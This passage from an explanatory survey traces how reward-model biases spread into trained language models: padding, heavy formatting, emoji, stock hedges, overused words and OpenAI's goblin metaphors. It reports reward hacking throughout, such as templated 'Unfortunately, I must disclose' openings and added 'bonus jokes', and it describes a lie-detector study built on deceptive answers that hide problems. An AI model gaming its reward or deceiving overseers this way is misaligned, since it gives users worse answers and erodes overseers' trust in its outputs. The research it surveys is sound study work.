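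Policies trained against these reward models picked up the patterns, and the effect was stronger when training kept scoring new answers from the current policy instead of one batch from the starting model. Each round of training makes formatted answers more common, so the next round has more of them to reward. One starting model, Llama-3-8B-it, already used a lot of bold text and lists before the experiment, so the reward models in this study can't have caused all of its formatting. Training against even the filtered reward model increased its use of both.

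### Tracking artifacts in a product

Most of this evidence comes from small research models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes the same problem in a product with millions of users, Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed 15 successive versions of the underlying model. Each time, it collected new conversations and human comparisons, retrained the reward models, and then trained the next version.

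The team monitored what it calls artifact features. Each is a small function that takes a reply and returns either a yes or no, such as whether the reply contains "I feel like...", or a number, such as its emoji count. The team compared these features between the replies that people preferred and those they rejected, and between the candidates that the reward model accepted for training and those it rejected. A feature that was more common among the preferred or accepted replies might be about to spread. The team also measured the features in the model's output after each stage of training, and filtered out comparisons in which the two replies differed too much in length or emoji count.

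Artifacts still appeared in versions 11 and 12, where the share of replies with emoji jumped. The reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but in only 43.7% on internal traffic. In a week-long trial of version 12, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce emoji, and decided that a new version's win rate with the reward model should stay below 65%. Too many emoji can't fully explain the failure, though, since version 11 also had plenty of them and raised the same engagement measure by 18.2%.

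Training on users' reactions also introduced a length bias. People usually gave a thumbs-up to the final answer and seldom to a clarifying question, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up scored long answers above useful questions. On formatting, Nie and colleagues report that 37% was unclosed or broken.

One of Meta's experiments suggests that the reward model doesn't cause every change in style. The team removed all emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute the increase to the policy copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations.

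Copying from earlier turns may well explain why the policy used emoji at all, but those turns were also present at the first step, so copying doesn't obviously explain the increase. Another possibility is that replies with emoji tended to be warmer or livelier, and the reward model gave higher scores to those qualities in the remaining words. If so, hiding a feature from the reward model doesn't remove the incentive to produce the traits that accompany it.

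### Separating length from quality

The most direct remedy for long answers is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every token. Some developers instead average the scores of several reward models or change what the reward model learns. *ODIN* (2024) does the latter by splitting the score in two.

ODIN has two final layers, called heads, instead of the usual one. They use the same internal features to produce separate scores for quality and length. Training fits the sum of the two scores to people's choices with the usual loss, so the sum can still account for a human preference for long answers.

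A second term in the loss sorts the information between the heads:

length term = |correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length).

This term reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score follows length exactly and the quality score has no correlation with it. A third term keeps the two heads from relying on the same combination of features. Since a quality head of all zeros would satisfy both terms, the researchers also fix the size of each head's weights. After training the reward model, they discard the length head and give the policy only the quality score.

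Suppose a 300-token answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.8 for length, and a 150-token answer scores 1.2 and 0.1. The totals, 1.8 and 1.3, correctly predict that people will pick the longer answer. Without the length head, the shorter answer scores higher.

The researchers trained ODIN on about 22,000 examples of ranked conversations. One measure of rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while agreement with people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Policies trained on the quality score did better at a given length than those trained with a length penalty, as judged by both GPT-4 and eight college students. One reason may be that a fixed penalty per token removes only a linear relationship between score and length.

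But the improvement looks smaller in the cases that matter most. When people preferred the shorter answer, the ordinary reward model also scored it higher 39.3% of the time, and ODIN did so 45.4% of the time, which is still less than half. A score can be uncorrelated with length overall and still fail to reflect many of the reasons a short answer is better.

The method also works on formatting. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with a separate head for bold text and lists. Its preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5% and its preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. Deleting every comparison that contained such formatting removed 57% of the data and produced a worse reward model.

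### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that such remedies can move a problem instead of solving it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a widely used reward model, with four runs at each of three length penalties: 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
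| Confidence the policy expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which has open-ended questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty controlled answer length, and the policy was as accurate as before on a multiple-choice test. Anyone who checked only these two measures would have called the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the decline.

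Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to the link between length and hedging. Qualifications add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to score the resulting blunter answer as confident. The policy can then gain less reward from length and more from sounding sure. This explains the rise in confidence fairly well. The loss of accuracy is much larger and could also have a simpler cause, since a policy that has to be brief has less room to work out an answer before giving it.

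A length penalty might also favor flattery. The same researchers examined 14,375 model responses to people who had described a personal conflict online and been judged in the wrong by other users. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. However, the training runs showed no significant increase in flattery.

The usual test of a remedy can miss all of this. Researchers typically score a fixed set of answers and check that the bias is gone, but the policy then writes different answers, in which length, confidence and quality may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test confined to the fixed set can always tell a successful remedy from a harmful one, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting model and give identical test results. Training removes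 the bias cleanly in one case, but in others it introduces a different bias or overcorrects.

They also rechecked a published method that adjusts scores for length after training. Across all the answers in one benchmark, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On a set of math problems, all five reward models favored longer answers after the correction.

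Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published remedies and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve were reported to improve the trained policy, but with no account of what happened to its other habits. The survey mostly proposes better measurement, in which researchers train a policy on the corrected reward and then check its length, confidence and flattery along with its accuracy, though this covers only the biases on the list.

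### Padding for human examiners

Students padded their answers long before language models did. When the SAT, an American college entrance test, added an essay in 2005, trained graders spent a few minutes on each one. Les Perelman, who helped direct undergraduate writing at MIT, studied the graded samples that the test's owner had published. He told *The New York Times* that essays of about 100 words got the lowest mark, essays of about 400 words got the highest, and length alone would predict the mark over 90% of the time.

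Better writers may also write more in the time allowed, so the pattern doesn't prove that padding worked, though a student could easily conclude that it did. Perelman later worked with students on a program that turned a few keywords into long, grammatical nonsense, and commercial essay-grading software gave the results high marks. So padding has precedents with both human and automatic graders.

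Students use the rubric exploit in exams too, when they aren't sure what the examiner wants and write down everything they know about the topic in the hope that some of it earns points. In both cases, the trained policy differs from human writers at most in how often it does this. Showing even that difference would require comparing the policy with human writers answering the same questions, and most of these experiments compare it only with its starting model.

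Lists and bold text also have precedents in ordinary human writing. Web articles with titles like "12 ways to save on heating" number their items for readers who skim, and students underline key terms so that a tired examiner will notice them. A policy that formats every answer this way, including two-sentence ones, uses these human devices even where they don't help the reader.

Of the features in this section, emoji are the best candidate for a use with no precedent in human writing. People put them in messages to friends and in marketing posts, but rarely use them to improve an exam answer. Arena voters showed no clear preference for emoji, while two of the model judges in Zhang and colleagues' test favored responses with them in about nine out of ten pairs. Emoji came from human writing, but people's votes don't explain why the judges favored them.

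## Hedging, apologies and stock phrases

Training can spread a phrase as easily as it spreads bold text, because a policy can add the same few words to almost any answer. Empty hedges and fixed phrases are artifacts if training spreads them without helping the reader. "Individual circumstances may vary" is an empty hedge because it fits any answer, right or wrong. A fixed opening or closing, such as "Certainly!" or "Would you like more details?", appears in the same place every time and may express no doubt. Calibrated statements of uncertainty are not artifacts. For example, "This test misses about one case in ten" helps a patient judge how far to trust a result, and it is calibrated if the test does miss about that many cases.

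A model's expressions of doubt often give some indication, though an unreliable one, of whether its answer is wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic on four-option questions. The models were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% when they expressed doubt, compared with 25% for guessing. They were badly overconfident, but a policy that learned to stop expressing doubt would still be less useful.

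### The model that began with "Unfortunately"

The clearest trained example comes from *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026), which used a dataset of 65,000 invented situations. In each, someone asks a model a question that bears on an awkward problem the model has information about, such as a data breach. The dataset supplies a truthful answer that discloses the problem and a deceptive one that hides it.

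The researchers used a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity to flag suspicious answers. They then simulated raters who chose a lie over the truthful answer 12% of the time if the detector had flagged it and 73% of the time if it had not. They fitted reward models to these choices and trained policies against them, starting from five Llama and six Qwen models with 0.6 to 405 billion parameters.

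To look for reward hacking, the researchers had GPT-4o review batches of the policies' answers and describe any patterns it found. GPT-4o also gave each batch two scores from 0 to 1, one for strange tokens and one for templated style, which the researchers averaged. According to the paper, nearly all answers from the smallest Qwen model opened with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then changed direction with "However". The Llama models showed milder patterns, mainly "Certainly" at the start and an offer of more information at the end. Llama's scores fell as the models got larger, while Qwen's fell less steadily.

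The two families differ less than it sounds. The smallest Qwen model scored 0.30 and the smallest Llama model 0.25. GPT-4o's summary describes the "Unfortunately" openings only as frequent, but the smallest Llama model as consistently ending with a question. These are a model judge's assessments, and a count of first words would have been more convincing.

The opening "Unfortunately, I must disclose" may have been rewarded because the dataset's truthful answers usually break bad news and its lies usually reassure. The phrase is therefore a good sign that a confession is coming, and a small reward model could predict many of the raters' choices from it alone. If it did, the policy learned to sound like someone confessing. In one printed answer, the policy admits that a factory employs children under 14, then adds that "we also have a maintenance plan for the next week".

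Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the opening earns a high reward regardless of content. Across the models, GPT-4o flagged about as much reward hacking in the deceptive answers as in the honest ones, which is better evidence for this than the three templated Qwen answers they print. Those three can't establish it, because all of them have bad news to disclose. Deleting the opening and scoring the same answers again would test the claim directly.

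Imitation alone can produce the phrase, without reinforcement learning. A different model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, had learned to imitate answers from this dataset but had not yet undergone reinforcement learning when it answered one question with "Unfortunately, no. I must disclose that". After reinforcement learning, it repeated the answer almost word for word. The researchers also kept every policy close to its starting model, partly to avoid reward hacking, so a template like this can develop without much drift. Similarly, the counseling policy came to open most of its replies with "Okay", an even more ordinary word.

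### Rewarded caution and punished doubt

Complaints about hedging began soon after ChatGPT's release. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) cite OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's list of ChatGPT's weaknesses, which included verbosity, self-doubt, refusals, repeated phrases and hedging. They blame reward models that give too high a score to phrases of no benefit to the user, such as safety warnings. They offer no measurements, and the ChatGPT of 2023 is out of date, but their account shows that researchers were already linking hedging and padding to the same training in 2023.

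In direct tests, however, reward models seem to score doubtful wording lower. Zhou and colleagues gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, paired with openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and doubtful openings implies that people would choose the plain wording more than 99% of the time.

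People's choices were much less lopsided. In the comparisons used to train that reward model, expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so the raters showed no matching preference for confidence. As with length, a slight human preference had become a strong one in the reward model, although the text in the capital-city test was much more artificial than the text in the comparisons.

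Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used and several near the top of a current leaderboard. The test took right and wrong answers to test questions and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some of them. A good scorer should rank plain right answers first, then hedged right ones, then hedged wrong ones, and plain wrong ones last. All five favored plain wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

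The bias was fairly easy to remove. The researchers averaged each reward model's internal activity on hedged answers and on plain ones, took the difference, and subtracted that component before the model computed its score. Each model then scored plain answers higher on questions it had judged correctly when the answers contained no hedges, and hedged answers higher on questions it had got wrong. The models therefore had usable information about their own reliability, which the penalty on hedged wording had been hiding. Their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

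Penalizing doubt can also mislead readers. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw only the beginning of an AI's answer to a hard trivia question and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on explicitly confident ones. A policy that stops producing phrases like "I'm not sure" will therefore seem certain to many readers, even if its answers never express certainty.

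Training against reward models that penalize doubt can produce a chatbot known for hedging, probably because the word "hedging" covers different things. The phrase Fein and colleagues tested admits doubt about a single checkable answer, which safety warnings and paragraphs saying that many factors are involved don't do.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to testing this sort of evasion. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to research questions to make many general claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, a specific answer about the benefits of exercise might explain how it lowers the risk of diabetes, while a vague one would say that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being". The four reward models in the study favored vague answers much more than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the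 pairs. The researchers suggest this may be because vague statements are harder to prove false and so lose fewer comparisons in the training data.

The exercise answer is vague but expresses no doubt. A reward model can therefore penalize "I'm not sure" and still give high scores to text that makes no definite claims, and a policy trained against it could learn to sound confident while saying very little. Length bias may worsen this by rewarding extra caveats, which would fit the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues.

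Results from one reward model give this explanation some direct support. Fein and colleagues found that five reward models penalized admitted doubt, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Skywork series. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, incidentally measured the same model's response to hedge words in longer pieces of advice. Across 799 pairs, the correlation between the difference in hedge words and the difference in score was only 0.07, so hedging was almost unrelated to the score.

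Puri and Prakash studied whether a reward model that learns to favor harmful medical advice will also favor harmful advice elsewhere. As a control, they trained a copy on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, labeling the politer answer as the better one. This brief extra training raised the correlation with hedge words to 0.26.

Polite advice in English is full of hedges ("you might want to consider"), and the politer answers contained 6.05 hedge words on average, compared with 4.43 in the others. A reward model trained on those labels can learn to reward hedges as well as courtesy, even though nobody had labeled an answer as better because it hedged. The politer answers were also 29% longer, and 41% of them had an exclamation mark where the other answer had none, so the hedges may not account for all of the change.

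The original reward model never scored harmful advice above sound advice in the 799 test pairs, but the politeness-trained copy did in 9.5% of them. Puri and Prakash think the copy's preference for hedges may be partly responsible, because the harmful answers in the test happened to contain more hedges. The harmful answers were also more reassuring, which would explain the result equally well. The experiment involved no policy, so it shows how a reward model can come to favor hedges but not how a policy trained on its scores would behave.

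These results suggest that whether a reward model rewards or penalizes hedging depends on the comparisons used to train it. For example, it may penalize honest doubt if the developer collected comparisons about trivia, or reward words like "perhaps" if the comparisons were about bedside manner.

### "Delve" and its relatives

Overused words are easier to count than hedges. In 2024, researchers noticed that "delve", "intricate" and "realm" had suddenly become much more common in scientific papers, and suspected chatbots. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether training on human preferences could cause this overuse.

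Researchers took 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and gave the first half of each to two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the pretrained network and Meta's finished assistant. Each version wrote a continuation, and the researchers compared how often the two used each word.

| Word | Pretrained network, uses per million words | Finished assistant, uses per million words |
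|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |

The increase for "nuanced" is more than 8,000%, but the pretrained network's 2.3 million words can have contained it only once or twice, so the percentage means little. "Underscore" is a more reliable example, with roughly ten uses in the pretrained network's continuations and 275 in the assistant's. The list also includes some flukes, such as "radar", which is there because several of the abstracts were about radar and the assistant stayed on the subject.

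Juzek and Ward also compared both models' text with the real second halves of the abstracts. Of the 814 words that the assistant used significantly more than the pretrained network, it used 813 significantly more than the human authors did. This is strong evidence that the excess appeared after pretraining. The comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because Meta also taught the assistant to follow instructions and made other changes. Meta's preference training for Llama 3 also used direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy on the preference comparisons themselves, instead of reinforcement learning against a reward model. The case is therefore closely related to reward-model overoptimization but not a pure example of it.

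To test the link to human preferences, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained many more of the assistant's favorite words. The researchers left out "delve" and 20 other notorious words in case participants recognized them. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, 52.4% of which favored the abstract with more of the words.

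Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their test treats every rating as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts. Its estimate is again 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points (calculated from the published figures). They report this estimate as significant because they compare it with zero. It isn't significantly different from 50%, the rate expected if participants had no preference.

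A real preference of 52.4% could still have a large effect if training amplified it, as it did the slight preference for longer answers. But the results for "nuanced" don't fit this explanation well. When the wordier abstract contained the word, people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that participants may have come to associate the word with chatbots. If so, raters a few years earlier might have liked it, but the experiment can't show whether this is the case.

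Such words could also spread if hurried raters take impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality. In a sample of the training data for Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had any. When the researchers added jargon to answers, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs.

Reward models may also respond to the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of one language model compared with others, and correlated this with the reward models' scores. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in magnitude, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model. If a reward model favors the style of one model family, a policy could pick up that family's characteristic words even if no rater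 liked them.

The words that chatbots are known to overuse came from people. Juzek and Ward note that almost all of them were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived. They suggest that preference training may have sped up an ordinary change in the language, perhaps because raters tend to be young. Another popular theory is that "delve" and similar words are more common in the raters' dialects of English, but follow-up work hasn't confirmed it.

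### Regret to inform you

People in offices wrote this kind of prose long before language models did. Lawyers write "to the best of our knowledge" to limit what a client can later hold against them, and officials describe a matter as "under review" when they would rather not say more. Employers open rejection letters with "We regret to inform you", which is very close to the smallest Qwen model's most common opening. Zhou and colleagues cite studies of hedging in presidential debates, TED talks and student presentations, and suggest that models could learn more ways to express doubt from podcasts, news transcripts and conversations between peers.

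Call centers offer an even closer precedent. Many companies grade their agents' calls against a checklist that includes a greeting, an expression of sympathy and a closing offer of help. An agent who has just failed to fix someone's internet connection may therefore still finish with "Is there anything else I can help you with today?" The agent says this specifically to satisfy a grader. The smallest Llama model's closing question serves the same purpose, so neither its form nor its use is new.

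A lawyer includes a caveat to protect someone, and a rejection letter expresses regret only when there is something to regret. A policy that has learned these phrases as a source of reward has no such limit on using them, so their frequency is the obvious place to look for novelty. Juzek and Ward's medical abstracts allow a comparison with human writers, which the lie-detector study does not. They show that the assistant overuses hundreds of words, nearly all of which any medical researcher might have chosen.

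## Goblins and gremlins in OpenAI's models

Juzek and Ward could compare only finished models, so they had to infer why words like "nuanced" had spread. OpenAI, as a developer, could examine the rewards directly. Its *Where the goblins came from*, published on April 29, 2026, traces a surge of metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its own products to one reward, which the company had designed to encourage a playful personality.

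The metaphors often described a small, hidden nuisance. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, ChatGPT user pants2 complained that the word "goblin" appeared in over half of conversations and quoted lines such as "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast".

### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. In ChatGPT, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so both words may still have been rare. The company didn't find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

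The increase was much larger in GPT-5.4, which came out in early 2026. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, each with its own instructions to the model. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives figures from OpenAI's charts for each personality.

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
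| Efficient and Professional | Fell |

The instructions for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality describe an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who must use playful language to undercut pretension. This personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. The word appeared about 78 times as often per response as it did in ChatGPT's other responses.

GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but its mentions of goblins rose again. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post written just before OpenAI's report, quotes Chatbot Arena confirming the increase. Chatbot Arena had plotted the frequency of creature words in its own traffic, where no instruction discouraged them.

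The post describes about an hour of testing that failed to reproduce the habit. Asked ten times for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. When five GPT models were asked what they would discuss about fantasy and adventure, only two of the 50 answers mentioned goblins. The post treats these results as evidence against a training artifact. But the prompts asked about creatures and fantasy, whereas users were complaining about metaphors in conversations on other subjects.

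### How OpenAI found the cause

The first clue was that the word "goblin" was concentrated in one personality. OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread it more evenly. But instructions to be playful could lead the model to use a word it had learned from people, even without a reward. Unchanged instructions can't easily explain a fortyfold increase between two models, though.

With the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the team then took answers the models had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. Keeping the task the same matters because some tasks, such as writing a fantasy story, call for goblins and might also tend to get higher scores. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to give higher scores to the answers with the creature words in 76.2%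 of the datasets the team examined.

The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not answers, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the score difference. The smallest number of datasets that can produce 76.2% is 21, with answers mentioning the creatures scoring higher in 16. If either kind of answer were equally likely to score higher in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, a result at least that favorable to the creatures would occur about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI also picked this reward out from among others, which makes a fluke somewhat more likely. But it would be quite a coincidence if the fluke involved the personality that produced most of the goblins.

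The comparison doesn't prove that the word itself caused the higher score. An answer that mentions a "little goblin" is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with "snag" in the same answers and scoring them again would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test. If the other playful qualities raised the score, hiding the word from the reward model might not make it less common. When Meta hid emoji from its reward model, emoji still became more common, possibly because they accompanied other qualities that the model rewarded.

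### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions. To find out whether the habit had spread, the team tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without those instructions, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if Nerdy answers went from 10 mentions per thousand to 100, other answers might have gone from 0.1 to 1. Both would have risen tenfold, though goblins would still be far more common in Nerdy answers.

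The figures from ChatGPT itself don't fit this well. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions grew about fortyfold under Nerdy but by only 64% under the default personality, and they fell under two others. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The training measurements may come from a single run, while two released models can differ in many other ways. Still, Quirky and Friendly had the largest increases after Nerdy, as one would expect if the habit spread most easily to personalities with a similar tone.

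OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the models' own writing became training data:

1. The reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the answers with high scores contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. Reinforcement learning makes such answers more likely, so the word appears in more of the model's samples.
4. Developers use some of these samples as examples for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate them.
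5. The model then produces the word even more readily.

The first three steps describe how any artifact spreads under a reward. The last two work by imitation, so they can keep a habit going after developers remove the reward that started it. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised training data. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI does not estimate how much of the spread came from this data and how much from reinforcement learning alone.

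An experiment inspired by OpenAI's report suggests that the order of training matters. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, told a small model to mention a goblin in every answer and gave it 10,000 ordinary prompts. Asked about the time in Perth, it cited "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". They then trained models to imitate the answers. When this training used only persona prompts, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the prompt used in training but in only 0.4% under other prompts. The gap was about as wide when the training prompt was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions.

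The habit did spread when the models had first learned it without a persona prompt. More training under persona prompts then raised goblin mentions from 40.2% to 72.8% under those prompts, and from 46.4% to 68.0% under other prompts. If ChatGPT behaves similarly, goblins in its general training data could have made later Nerdy training affect every personality. This is only an analogy, because Zhao and colleagues trained the models to imitate examples that each contained a goblin, while OpenAI's reward favored some answers over others.

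### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. Much of that drop required no change to the model. If former Nerdy users had started getting the same kind of answers as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%.

OpenAI removed the reward that favored goblins from later training and filtered creature words out of the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the instruction the day before OpenAI's report came out. It prohibits the model from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".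 The ban appears twice in Codex's instructions, which are more than 3,500 words long. OpenAI's report includes a command that removes the ban.

An instruction can suppress a habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI mentions this instruction only in connection with Codex. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) describes a long conversation about a presentation, held after OpenAI had explained the problem, in which ChatGPT called converting PowerPoint files "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie". The writer added "And don't mention goblins!" to the personal instructions that ChatGPT applies to every chat.

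Northeastern University (2026) quoted a researcher, Riedl, who expects other quirks to follow as companies hurry out new models. It called the retirement of Nerdy a quick fix, but that description leaves out the changes to the reward and the data, which address the cause OpenAI identified. Those changes depended on somebody noticing the word. "Goblin" stands out in an answer about spreadsheets, but a more ordinary word might have spread just as far without prompting complaints.

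Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy that doesn't require knowing the word in advance. They added a KL penalty only to the model's default behavior, meaning its answers without a persona or other system instruction. They then trained a model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". With the penalty, mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. A developer could use this to keep a playful personality's habits from spreading. The penalty would probably have to be in place early, though, because it also preserves any goblin mentions already in the default behavior.

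### Where the word came from

OpenAI's account is about how mentions of goblins multiplied, and readers have proposed several human sources for the word itself. One is a blog post, *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search* (Willison, 2025), published on September 6, 2025, two months before OpenAI noticed the pattern. Willison nicknamed the model "Research Goblin" after it persistently researched the history of some caverns in Exeter, comparing it to a goblin because it is industrious, "not quite human and not entirely trustworthy".

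The habit predates Willison's post. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that "gremlin" first appeared in the blogger's own chat history on November 23, 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o, and "goblin" on March 27, 2025, probably with the same model. One person's chats can't show how common the words were, but OpenAI also says that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1. Willison's nickname also differs in meaning, since it describes a hard-working assistant and the later metaphors often describe a nuisance.

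Ace Linguist suggests Tumblr as a more likely source. Its users have long called themselves things like "art goblin", and the usage spread to Reddit. Both sites' owners reportedly made deals in 2024 to let OpenAI train on their content, though Ace Linguist couldn't establish which models used it. A commenter replying to pants2 pointed out that engineers often blame "gremlins in the machine" for unpredictable faults. Another, replying to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, quoted an early Unix manual in which "a gnome deep in the system" collects whatever the user types. The model didn't necessarily learn the metaphor from any single one of these sources.

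None of these sources explains the frequency. Tumblr slang might explain why a model uses "goblin" humorously, but not why the word became about 40 times as common under one personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The reward helps explain that increase, but it could favor goblins only after the model had produced some. So people probably supplied the word and its playful use, and training made it common. If so, the frequency would be new, but OpenAI compares its models only with one another, not with human writing.

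### An unidentified scorer

OpenAI refers to a "reward signal" but doesn't say what produced the scores. It could have been a trained reward model or a model judge with a description of the Nerdy personality. Shortly before the report came out, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of human raters had been very fond of goblins and that training had exaggerated their taste. Someone later wrote, in a reply to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, that Alexander was right. But OpenAI confirmed only that a reward favored goblins, and it didn't mention raters in its report.

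OpenAI doesn't explain why the scorer gave higher scores to responses that mentioned creatures. A scorer meant to reward playful language might count any mention of a goblin as playful, even when the joke isn't funny. Alternatively, a model used as the judge might have learned a preference for goblins from earlier chatbots' writing and passed it on through its scores.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a judge can pass on a trait this way. The researchers had two model judges score every answer, then split the reward into what the judges agreed on and how they differed. The difference accounted for only a few percent of the variation in reward, but removing it stopped the trait from reaching the policy. Replacing the scores with rankings had no detectable effect, so even a judge's very slight preference could pass on the trait if it changed which answers ranked higher.

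If OpenAI's scorer was a model judge with this kind of preference, filtering creature words from the training data would not change that preference. OpenAI says it removed the reward signal, but doesn't say whether it also stopped using the model that produced it.

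## Fiction and jokes written to a model's taste

OpenAI hasn't said what scored the Nerdy answers. In a 2025 experiment with jokes, the only judge was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* on the writer Gwern's website lists the experiment as "Generating the Funniest Joke With RL (According to GPT-4.1)" and credits it to an author called agg. The winning jokes are grammatical and use everyday words, but they have no point to understand. Fiction can fail in the same way, but the failure is harder to spot because readers expect some literary prose to be obscure.

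### Jokes for GPT-4.1

The policy was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It wrote jokes, GPT-4.1 scored them, and agg trained Qwen3-8B on those scores with the same group-average method that Baldo and colleagues used for counseling.

At first, agg asked GPT-4.1 to rate how funny each joke was from 1 to 5. Qwen soon produced almost nothing but classic jokes. This is barely an exploit, since old jokes survive because people laugh at them. But agg found the repetition boring and wrote a more detailed rubric that also rewarded originality.

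Under this rubric, the score rose and the jokes became absurd. Qwen also started adding "bonus jokes" at the end, and GPT-4.1 rewarded them. One joke with a tiny alien spaceship added got 6 out of 10 for humor and 7 for originality, which agg thought too generous. The highest-scoring joke of the run, with a total of 20, didn't amuse agg much either.

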